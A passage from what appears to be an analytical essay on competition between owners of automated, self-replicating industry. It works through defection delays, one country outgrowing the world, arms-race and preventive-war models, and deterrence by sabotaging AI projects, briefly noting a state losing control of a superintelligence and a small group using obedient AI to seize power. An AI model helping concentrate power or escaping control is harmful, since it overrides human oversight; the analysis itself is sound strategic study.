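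Punishing the permissive country would also become harder. A 2010 American law pushed Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States. Such threats work because tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, but a haven for automated factories could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell's only counterpoint is what he calls a tenuous hope that AI might help governments notice defections sooner and commit credibly to punishing them.

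A government can stop the biggest savers among its own companies from outgrowing the rest. Trammell mentions a rule that would make every owner spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American law requires of charitable foundations. Nobody has the authority to impose such a rule across countries.

### How long a defection can go unanswered

Without such an authority, restraint depends on how soon the others can answer a defection. Suppose two equal owners agree to grow at a rate *r*. One of them secretly switches to a faster rate *g*, and after a detection delay *T* the other switches too. By then the defector has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>*gT*</sup> and the other by a factor of *e*<sup>*rT*</sup>. Dividing one by the other gives the defector's lead:

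lead = *e*<sup>(*g* − *r*)*T*</sup>

From then on both grow at *g*, so the defector keeps the same proportional lead. The table gives the defector's size relative to the other owner's. The rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Detection delay | *r* = 0.4, *g* = 0.8 | *r* = 2, *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 1 year | 1.49 | 7.4 |
| 2 years | 2.23 | 55 |

At the slower rates, a three-month delay gives the defector a lead of about 11%, and a two-year delay gives it a lead of about 123%. Growth in the last column is five times as fast, so the other owner has to respond in one-fifth of the time to keep the lead equally small.

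The delay includes the time to notice the new factories, agree that they break the deal and decide what to do, but not the time to convert industry from consumer goods to machinery. Both owners have to make that conversion, so if they convert at the same pace, it postpones the lead without changing its final size.

Whether defecting is worthwhile also depends on what follows it. Take the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as yearly amounts. Mutual restraint pays each owner 4 a year. A defector gets 5 a year until the other responds, and then 2 a year because both are expanding, plus some amount *v* for being permanently ahead. If the defector discounts the future at a rate ρ, restraint is the better choice when

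*e*<sup>−ρ*T*</sup> > 1/(3 − *v*)

With a high discount rate of 0.5 a year and no value in staying ahead, restraint holds if defection is detected in less than 2.2 years. If staying ahead is worth 1 a year, the limit falls to 17 months. If it is worth 2 or more, defecting is always more profitable than restraint. Quick detection discourages defection because it shortens the profitable period and leaves the defector with a smaller lead.

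A lead of 11% probably matters little, because ordinary differences in efficiency between two countries could easily be larger. With a lead of 123%, the defector can match everything its rival builds and still have more than half its own output left. But even this lead may not be decisive if there are more than two owners. If five owners start out equal and one grows to 2.2 times the size of each of the others, it is still much smaller than the other four combined. At the slower rates in the table, it would need about three and a half years to match them, assuming they didn't respond.

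Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between output and power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia. A lead in output matters more if the owner can turn it into something the others can't counter, such as a reliable defence against nuclear weapons. It also matters more if larger economies grow faster, because then even an 11% lead widens.

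### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson examines that case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether a country could come to produce far more than all its rivals combined through growth alone, without conquering anyone or breaking international rules. The essay is openly speculative and leaves aside the chance that others would use force to prevent this.

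If every country grows exponentially at the same rate, none can outgrow the others. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. But growth in an automated economy may itself speed up, because output pays for more machine labour, which produces more output and better technology. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

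where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose country A starts with 60% of world output and grows at 30% a year, while country B starts with 40% and grows at 20%.

| Years | Output of A | Output of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
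| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives A infinite output after three years and four months, so it must break down before then, but the argument only requires it to hold until A is far ahead.

Countries that trade freely with one another grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc of all the other countries. Davidson therefore puts the threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world at half of world output. A country above it could stop trading with the others and still grow faster than all of them together.

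The United States might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would put the American share at about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, because eight times the current American share of a quarter would be twice the world's output. That ratio is now one third, and eight times one third corresponds to a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

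A country above the threshold would still depend on others for essential equipment. Without the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. Each country's share of total output stays the same, so the leader can still outgrow the rest once it recovers. Recovery takes 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and eleven days if it doubles every week. An owner therefore loses less by turning on its trading partners when growth is faster.

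However, assuming an equal loss for everyone is generous to the leader, which might lose far more than its rivals if it couldn't make chips at all. Davidson thinks a leader would more likely separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that protects its lead.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. To prevent such copying, a leader would have to keep its best AI, chips and robots out of other countries' hands, and its own companies would be working against that effort. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. If an American AI shows German workers how to build robots in a German factory, both those robots and the ones they go on to build will be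 in Germany.

Copying matters so much because Davidson's equation ties each country's growth to its own output, as though a country learned only from what it made itself. If every improvement spread everywhere at once, growth would depend on world output instead, and all countries would speed up together. A would then stay at 60% however fast the world grew. The real outcome would lie between these two cases.

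Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group seizing power in the United States and using obedient AI to organise such an effort. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

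Members of an alliance that tried this would have reason to worry that some of them would later do it to the rest. If 51 of 100 equal competitors can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer never to start. Davidson doubts this worry would always stop them, because a common ideology could hold the alliance together. A single country would have less to fear, since its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

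### Resources that nobody owns yet

A lead based on better technology might not last. Once technology nears its physical limits, the leader has little left to discover and the others can catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming unowned resources while still ahead. For example, less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, it might take 90% of that energy and keep it.

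It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the energy. It could if the first to arrive has a large advantage. In a conversation published by Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss several such advantages, including scarce orbital slots and factories in space, whose products don't need to be launched from Earth. They also discuss whether SpaceX, which could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

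Similar races could start on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a leader could cover parts of the high seas with solar farms or buy exclusive rights to important minerals before others saw their value. Such races make restraint harder because an owner who holds back can make up for slower growth later by reinvesting more, but may never obtain a site that a rival has occupied.

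### Head starts and followers

The threshold of half of world output assumes that every country automates at the same time. A smaller country could also outgrow the rest if it started early enough. A country with 5% of world output would have to grow to 19 times its size to match the other 95%, which takes a little over four doublings. If the rest of the world didn't grow, this would take more than four years with output doubling every year, or about 18 weeks with output doubling every month. A six-month head start would raise the country's share from 5% to only 7% with yearly doubling, but to 77% with monthly doubling.

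Davidson does a similar calculation for a hypothetical company with $1 trillion of factories and machines and a monopoly on the best AI, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. To overtake them within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings multiply it by 512. Davidson at first thought this unlikely because he expected doubling to take about a year at that stage. He later found it more plausible because AI could improve a great deal before the company began to expand its factories.

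Copying may not help competitors if the leader introduces a new design every few weeks. Engineers need months to take a new machine apart, understand it and set up a factory to make it, so the copy would be obsolete before anyone could produce it. Fewer secrets might also leak once AI systems do the research and very few people know the details.

This assumes that the followers rely on human engineers. If they have AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up about as much as inventing, and copiers start with more clues. The followers might develop such AI themselves or buy access to the leader's. They may also have bargaining power. A supplier like ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait a few months for a second customer with good AI. The disagreement is largely about whether other countries get comparable AI before the leader passes half of world output.

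Trammell gives a different reason to expect followers to stay behind. For the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because their workers became much more productive when they got modern machines and methods. When machines no longer need workers, a large workforce won't help a country catch up this way. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Natural resources could help some countries, but resources earn only about 5% of world income.

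If Trammell is right, copying the leader's technology lets a follower grow as fast as the leader, but no faster, so the gap between them stays the same. To close it, the follower would have to reinvest a larger share of its output.

### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies because they could sustain a higher savings rate or care less about environmental rules. An industrial explosion could then shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to develop advanced AI.

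Governments can force people to save. The Loop's *Playing the long game*, an article on a political science blog, gives the example of an autocracy that bans popular consumer goods to raise savings and investment, which voters in a democracy would resist. Trammell's account of growth suggests that such measures would matter more after automation. Today, saving more can't raise the growth rate permanently because there aren't enough workers. With full automation, saving more raises the growth rate for as long as people keep doing it. Trammell expects those who persistently save the most, and invest it well, to end up owning nearly everything.

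The size of an autocracy's advantage over a democracy depends on whether voters demand a fixed amount of consumption or a fixed share of output. Suppose two countries each start with an output of 1, and the amount they reinvest grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. The democracy keeps consumption at its present level of 0.8, while the autocracy cuts it to 0.5 and keeps it there. After five years the democracy produces 11.7 and the autocracy 27.8. The autocracy never produces more than 2.5 times as much as the democracy, and the democracy could cancel that lead by automating 14 months earlier. By the fifth year the democracy consumes only 7% of its output, although nobody's living standards have fallen. If voters instead demand a fixed share of output, the gap keeps widening, as it did between the country that reinvested half its output and the one that reinvested everything.

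In Binder's model of the changeover, the benefit of reinvestment levels off at about 70%, so an autocracy would gain nothing early on by forcing a higher rate. Freedom to burn coal and gas might help it more at that stage.

There is little historical evidence that autocracies generally grow faster than democracies. MIT Technology Review reports on a study, co-authored by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which found that countries that became democracies had a GDP 20% higher after 25 years than they would have had otherwise. According to The Loop, autocracies dominate lists of the fastest-growing countries over a decade, but they also tend to be poorer and so have more room to grow.

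This evidence may not carry over to an automated economy. Acemoglu attributes part of the democratic advantage to broad investment, especially in health and skills, which would contribute much less to production once robots did the work. Automation could also remove one reason autocrats limit growth. Park (2025), in *Divergence of Modernization*, models rulers who hold back investment as their country develops, because education makes people more productive but also more likely to demand a change of regime. With robots, a ruler could expand the factories without educating anyone, but might still have to worry about whoever controls the robots.

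### Reasons to hold back anyway

Even an owner with rivals has reasons not to put everything into growth, because people want to enjoy some of what their factories make. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, so demand for consumption would be large for years. After output had doubled three times, though, today's level of consumption would take up only a tenth of it, so the owner would give up little growth by providing that much.

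An owner that depends on a rival's chips has a reason to avoid alarming others. This dependence can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The reason is strongest in the early years, before the owner can replace its imports or recover quickly from losing them.

Safety can even help an owner outgrow competitors in the long run. Suppose a reckless owner grows at 0.8 a year but has a 10% chance each year of an accident that destroys nine tenths of its factories. Its long-run growth rate is 0.8 − 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.57. A careful owner who spends a fifth of the reinvested output on preventing such accidents grows at 0.64 and eventually overtakes the reckless one. Similarly, Trammell argues that over a long enough period, nearly all wealth goes to investors who approximately follow the Kelly rule, which means taking the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth.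 Investors who take more risk tend to go bust.

In the short run the reckless owner will probably be ahead. It has a 73% chance of getting through the first three years without an accident, and it is then 1.6 times as large as the careful owner. If it can use that lead to shut the careful owner out, the careful owner never gets the chance to overtake it. The calculation also assumes that an accident hurts only the owner who causes it. If an accident would destroy the rival's factories too, the careful owner grows more slowly because of its precautions and is still exposed to the reckless owner's accidents.

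Fear of a catastrophe can both encourage and discourage restraint. It raises ρ in Ramsey's formula, so a fearful owner consumes more now and reinvests less. But the owner also cares less about losing the benefits of cooperation later, which makes a quick gain from defecting more attractive.

Growing wealth might make people more cautious, since someone who already has plenty gains little from more and has a lot to lose. But Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that new goods can reverse this effect, making people less willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer. If people expected the next few doublings to bring a treatment for ageing, for example, they would have a reason to hurry even without a rival.

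## When growing production leads to arms races and attack

An owner who expands production quickly also gains the means to arm, even without intending to. Mines and steelworks can supply a tank factory as easily as a tractor factory, and a plant that assembles delivery drones could assemble armed ones. Rivals therefore have to consider what a growing industry could make as well as what it makes now.

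### From factories to weapons

Drone warfare already ties military strength closely to civilian industry. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the commentator Charles Ferguson (2026) expects four things to determine military power, leaving aside nuclear weapons: drone-making capacity, AI and its computing infrastructure, battlefield data to train it on, and the political and organisational ability to use them all. Ferguson reports that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and expects to make ten million in 2026, while Chinese manufacturers should make 8 to 15 million. The United States has a far larger economy than Ukraine, but its December 2025 plan aimed for only 300,000 military drones by 2027. A country with a large economy still needs industries that can switch to making weapons, and those take time to build.

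A self-replicating production system would consist largely of such industries, because it has to make machine tools, motors and robots to copy itself. It could also switch to weapons faster than human-run industry. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach about one aircraft an hour until 1944, partly because it had to train a large workforce. Robots would need only new instructions, but the factory would still need new tooling and might have to get explosives or guidance chips from outside.

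Fast growth also makes existing stockpiles matter less. Suppose an owner has always put 5% of output into weapons that never wear out. If the economy grows at 3% a year, the stockpile equals 20 months of total output at the current rate. If output doubles every year, it equals only 26 days. A rival with the same output and no weapons could then match the stockpile in under four weeks by producing only weapons. Neighbours would learn very little from counting weapons, and would have to guess how quickly the factories could convert.

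An owner can't easily help its rivals guess correctly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes a similar difficulty before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake because they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. An owner whose factories can switch to weapons in a week faces much the same problem. Its rivals would have no reason to believe a denial, and a demonstration would show them what to disrupt.

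Peaceful owners can therefore frighten each other into arming. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Convertible factories are an extreme case of the second problem, because they may not be military preparations at all until they switch to military production.

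### Spending that settles or runs away

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed the best-known model of such a spiral between the world wars, and applied it to the arms spending of Europe's two alliances before 1914. It has one equation for each side:

*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *G*

*dy*/*dt* = *lx* − *by* + *H*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. *G* and *H* are standing grievances or ambitions, which would lead each side to arm even if the other had no arms.

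Arms levels settle if the product of the two sides' cost brakes, *ab*, is greater than the product of their reactions to each other's arms, *kl*. If *kl* is greater, arms grow without limit. Suppose both sides have a reaction of 0.4, a cost brake of 0.5 and a grievance of 1. Each then settles at 1/(0.5 − 0.4), or 10 units of arms. If both reactions rise to 0.6, arms never settle and eventually grow at a rate of 0.1 a year, doubling about every seven years.

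Faster factories don't by themselves make a stable arms race unstable. If both sides carry out every decision ten times as fast, all four coefficients rise tenfold and the condition for stability, *ab* > *kl*, still holds. But an already unstable race also grows ten times as fast, so arms that would have doubled in 80 months double in eight.

Growing wealth is more dangerous to stability, because a given quantity of arms burdens a richer owner less. If the cost brake is inversely proportional to output and output doubles every year, the brake falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in about four months, and an arms race that was settling starts to escalate without limit. This assumes that each weapon still alarms the other side as much as before. If owners reacted only to the share of output that a rival spends on arms, growth wouldn't upset the balance.

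Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. An owner who did would ask whether its weapons were enough to prevent an attack.

### Enough weapons to deter

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modeled a missile war between two nuclear states. They found that both arms races and disarming races could lead to either war or peace.

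Whether a state attacks depends on how much damage it expects from retaliation. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* describes two thresholds for this damage. If a state expects more damage than the upper threshold, it won't start a war. If it expects less than the lower threshold, it will still consider war as a way to settle a dispute. Between the two, states aren't inclined to attack, but they aren't firmly deterred either.

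In a simplified example, each missile in a first strike destroys half an enemy missile on average. A hundred surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, but a state might attack if it expected 40 or fewer enemy missiles to survive.

| Missiles on each side | Survivors of a first strike | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | Either side might attack |
| 120 | 60 | Grey area |
| 300 | 150 | Each side deters the other |

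Both sides reach mutual deterrence when they build up from 60 missiles to 300, and lose it if they disarm back to 60. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* also finds a limit to safe disarmament. In its model, states choose both how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by restraining military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows.

Other researchers changed the assumptions of Intriligator and Brito's model and got less encouraging results. In most of their versions, an arms race has little chance of ending in stable peace. Their results also suggest that mutual disarmament to moderate levels is safe, although almost complete disarmament may not be.

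When arms output grows with the economy, the side that grows more slowly can lose its ability to deter an attack even while its arsenal is growing. Suppose both sides start with 300 missiles, and one arsenal doubles every year and the other every two years. After 16 months, the slower side has 473 missiles and the faster side has 746. A first strike by the faster side would then leave the slower side with 100 missiles, the minimum it needs to be sure of deterring an attack. After 22 months, fewer than 40 would survive.

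The slower side could prolong deterrence by hiding or protecting its missiles. If each attacking missile destroyed only a tenth of an enemy missile on average, deterrence would last about six and a half years instead of 16 months. But if better weapons let each attacking missile destroy at least one enemy missile, two equal arsenals could never deter each other, however large they grew.

### Production spent on stopping production

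Rivals can also use part of their output to disrupt each other's factories without a missile war. *Coevolution of competing systems* (Albornoz and Parravano, 2009) models this with groups of identical units that compete for a shared supply of a resource. The paper compares the units to enzymes in a cell, machines in a factory and dealers in a drug gang. Each group turns the resource into products and can devote some of them to "inhibitors", which temporarily disable units.

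The model's main variables are the supply of the resource, the size of the teams in which units work, the share of output used to make inhibitors, and a critical rate of production. Units in larger teams take in the resource faster, but an inhibitor that hits one unit also blocks the idle units in its team. A group starts to make inhibitors when its production falls below the critical rate. It stops making them if production falls below half that rate, because its output is then too low to support them.

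Conflict outlasts the shortage that started it because making inhibitors leaves the group with fewer products. Suppose the critical rate is 60 products a day. When output falls below 60, the group starts attacking and turns a sixth of its output into inhibitors. When the supply recovers, total output climbs back to 65. A group at peace would keep all 65 products, but this one has only 54 left after making inhibitors, so it is still below the critical rate and keeps attacking. It stops only when total output reaches 72, which leaves it with 60 products.

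In a simulation with 20 groups, full-scale attack by one side benefited only groups whose units worked alone. They gave up one product for each inhibitor, which could block four units in a well-organised rival. Total production fell by about 10% when all groups of one kind attacked. An attacker's peaceful neighbours gained even more than the attacker if they were also loosely organised, because they benefited from the damage without giving up products to cause it.

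Albornoz and Parravano then let the groups evolve over 1,500 generations, with the most productive leaving more copies of themselves. The outcome depended on how much of the resource there was, compared with what all the units could process at full capacity:

| Supply as a share of full capacity | Result |
|---|---|
| Below a tenth | Attacks make little difference and most groups are well organised |
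| A tenth to a third | Attacks are frequent and loosely organised groups do well |
| A third to a half | Long calm periods alternate with violent ones |
| Above a half | Violent periods become rarer and shorter |

Scarcity therefore encouraged conflict at some levels, but not at the most extreme. If production capacity kept doubling while the supply stayed fixed, owners who began with enough for everybody would within two doublings reach the levels of scarcity that encouraged conflict. This is an extrapolation, because the model has a fixed number of units and none of them replicate.

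Albornoz and Parravano also assume that a drop in production triggers an attack, rather than letting the groups choose when to attack, and conflict persists largely because of that rule. A real owner could notice that peace would leave it better off and stop at 65. The finding about teams depends less on the rule and probably applies better to industry. A highly integrated production system, with one chip plant supplying every factory, would be efficient in peacetime but easy to cripple.

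### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

War can start even between owners who know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. In Fearon's example, a rising state A and a declining state B divide some benefit every year, such as the output of a disputed mining region. Either can go to war, and the winner keeps the whole benefit forever. Next year A will be stronger and will demand a larger share. A can promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise, so B may do better by attacking now. In this commitment problem, B fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, rather than a later attack by A.

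If A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> this year and *p*<sub>2</sub> from next year on, Fearon shows that B attacks when

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>

Here δ is the value today of one unit of benefit next year, and *c* is the harm a war does to B, measured in years of the disputed benefit. The formula applies as long as A's later demand is less than the whole benefit.

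Suppose two rivals start out equal, but A's output doubles every year and B's every two years. If power follows the share of output, A's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to about 59% after one year and 67% after two. Suppose also that the shift stops after one year and that both rivals value next year's benefit at 95% of this year's (δ = 0.95), which makes the whole future benefit worth 20 times this year's. Since A can't demand more than the whole benefit, B attacks if a war would cost it less than nine years' worth, or 45% of the total. If B valued next year's benefit at less than about 85% of this year's, it wouldn't attack even if war cost it nothing.

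The 45% is so high because A makes all the demands. A stronger A will leave B barely as well off as a war would, so B doesn't save much by keeping the peace now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining side make the offers instead, which means that it keeps whatever peace saves. If both sides are very patient, the declining side then attacks when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefit that war destroys. For the one-year shift, losses above 8% prevent an attack. Real bargaining power would presumably lie somewhere between the two models, so the answer could be anywhere from 8% to 45%.

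The shift wouldn't stop after a year, however. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, finds that slow but persistent shifts can cause war too, sometimes after a delay. Extending Powell's calculation over more years gives the losses that would be needed to prevent an attack:

| Years ahead | Faster side's share | Losses needed if very patient | Losses needed if δ = 0.95 |
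|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 14% | 9% |
| 5 | 85% | 26% | 14% |

A declining owner who looks five years ahead is therefore willing to accept a much more destructive war than one who looks one year ahead.

Military power may not be proportional to output. Forethought's conversation on industrial growth suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. If so, the chance of winning would rise much faster than the share of output. But an owner can double its output by building more of the same factories, which wouldn't improve its weapons.

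Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same kind of problem, because waiting gives the other side that advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play can't help if the first betrayal is fatal. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*, being attacked lowers it by *f*, and war destroys a share *d* of the benefit. No peaceful division is safe if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys 20% of the benefit, equal rivals pass this threshold when striking first gives more than a 62.5% chance of winning.

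Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, they didn't treat that advantage as reason enough for war. It more plausibly leaves less room to settle an existing dispute. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states do worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate, because deterrence then needs large arsenals and wars still happen. When the advantage is very large, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller.

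The cost of those arsenals can be a reason to fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if the losses from fighting are smaller than the cost of defending the status quo. For example, if both sides spend 20% of their output on arms, at least one would prefer a war that destroys less than 20%.

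In an economy that reinvests everything, spending 20% of output on arms would eventually reduce output by far more than 20%. An owner who could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year would grow at only 0.64, and after five years would produce 55% less than it would have without the arms. This larger loss would make the owner more tempted to get the war over with.

Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. An owner of self-replicating factories could, for instance, sell its rival some of the faster machines. This would address the rival's fear, but the owner would have to give up its lead, and one who wanted the lead more than peace would refuse.

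### The molecular manufacturing debate

A generation ago, nanotechnology researchers debated a similar danger from molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom, including more of the machines. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the physicist Mark Gubrud warned that such machines could multiply a country's arsenal very quickly and might undermine nuclear deterrence. Countries that could make everything at home would also depend less on trade, so they would have less to lose by fighting. A small lead could become decisive, giving the leading side a reason to press on and its rival a reason to strike early.

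The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002, expected an arms race with nanofactories to be less stable than the nuclear arms race. Nuclear weapons need large industrial plants that other countries can watch, while a small nanofactory would be easy to hide and could produce and test new designs quickly. Rivals would therefore know less about each other's weapons and have less time to respond to an attack.

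The German physicist Jürgen Altmann was more concerned with military technologies that might arrive sooner. His book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) recommended early limits on developments such as very small robots and uncrewed armed vehicles, and treated molecular manufacturing as a more distant and uncertain possibility.

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so there has never been much evidence on how fast one could copy itself. Gubrud's argument depends on production growing faster than rivals can respond, which ordinary robots and machine tools might also achieve without atomic precision. The argument about secrecy applies less well to these machines, because a workshop the size of a garden shed is easy to hide but the steelworks, power plants and mines needed to supply thousands of them are not.

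### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals can see a dangerous project, they can threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this form of deterrence for advanced AI and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* issue argues that rivals have reason to intervene because a state that built a superintelligence might either control it and undermine their security, or lose control of it and undermine everybody's. A threat of cyberattack might be enough to deter the state.

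Critics doubted that states would carry out such threats. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival made its lead in AI permanent, though they thought the arrangement would need stabilising measures.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* divides the proposal into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a proposal can be unlikely overall even when each of its three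 steps is fairly likely.

Much of Delaney's doubt is about when to act. An AI project grows gradually and may never cross a line as obvious as a nuclear launch. Delaney also offers a counterargument, that a saboteur can show where the line is by starting small, with a cyberattack or a cut cable, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. Industrial growth has even fewer obvious lines, since an owner that doubles its steel output may be preparing for war or building houses.

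Sabotage would also do less lasting harm to factories that can replace themselves. Destroying half of an industry that doubles every year sets its owner back one year. Destroying 90% sets the owner back 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years at that speed but only 17 weeks if output doubles every five weeks. The saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would risk a war.

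An attacker would do better to target whatever the factories can't replace, such as a chip plant that supplies the whole system or the data centre that runs Carl Feynman's workshops. Delaney notes that AI computing is now centralised and fairly easy to damage, but that the leader could move it underground or spread it over many sites. Protecting it would take money and time, and a rival might catch up in the meantime.

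Whether owners should protect these targets depends on which danger seems worse. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage should want data centres to be remote and imperfectly secured, so that rivals can watch and disrupt them without killing many people. People who fear sabotage more should want them hardened. But hardening recreates the security dilemma, because even an owner who does it purely for defence removes the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance.

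### What could make attack too costly

All these arguments for instability depend on the losses from war being small enough to make it worth fighting. Fast growth might reduce those losses in one respect, because factories would be quicker to replace. Suppose growth eventually stops at a resource limit, so that a war only delays when the winner reaches it. If output doubles every year and δ is 0.95, losing half of all factories delays everything by a year and reduces the future benefit by about 5%. Losing 90% reduces it by about 16%. The 5% reduction is well below the 14% that would prevent an attack in the five-year example, and the 16% reduction is only just above it.

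However, growing production can't replace the people killed in a war, and nuclear weapons would kill a great many. If the rivals start out equal, neither Fearon's model nor Powell's predicts an attack when the declining side expects war to do it harm worth more than half of everything at stake. A nuclear exchange could easily do more harm than that. Delaney expects even an early superintelligence to have trouble disarming a nuclear power. Command systems can stay disconnected from outside networks, and an attempt to block missile launchers with swarms of tiny drones might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

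Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in production would end in war between nuclear powers, but it is weaker if the leader can mass-produce defences. An owner that started with 100 interceptors and doubled the number every year would have 1,600 after four years, perhaps enough to stop the enemy missiles that survived its first strike. A rival that expected this would have a reason to act while its missiles could still get through. Deterrence also does not protect companies or most states, which have no nuclear weapons and may have no nuclear ally willing to fight over a factory.

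Dispersed production makes a surprise attack less rewarding, because no single strike can end the production of an owner with thousands of small sites that can each help rebuild the others. But dispersal also protects an aggressor from sabotage and makes it harder for others to see what the owner is building. Ferguson argues that the parts of AI weapons are already so widespread and easy to conceal that even cooperating great powers could probably never control them fully. Agreements to limit production would face the same difficulty.

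Owners who trade for goods they need have more to lose from war with each other. Delaney adds that even a dominant state might leave a weaker rival alone, since a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth and end profitable trade. Trade deters attack only to the extent that the goods are hard to seize. An owner who could capture a supplier's chip plant intact, along with the people or AI systems that know how to run it, would lose little by conquering that supplier.

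Trade can prevent a war when conquest would ruin the rival's plant. Suppose fighting would destroy 10% of what is at stake, and losing the rival's chips would remove another 8% of the remainder. The total loss is about 17%, which is enough to deter the very patient owner in the earlier example, who looks two years ahead. If that owner learns to make its own chips, the loss falls back to 10% and attacking becomes worthwhile.

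## Which systems multiply when many compete

Competing self-replicating factories could become dangerous even if no owner attacked or broke a promise, because selection favours the systems that multiply fastest. The faster these systems grow relative to the rest, the sooner they outnumber the others.

### How a faster type takes over

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation. For each type of system *i*,

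*dx*<sub>*i*</sub>/*dt* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ḡ*)

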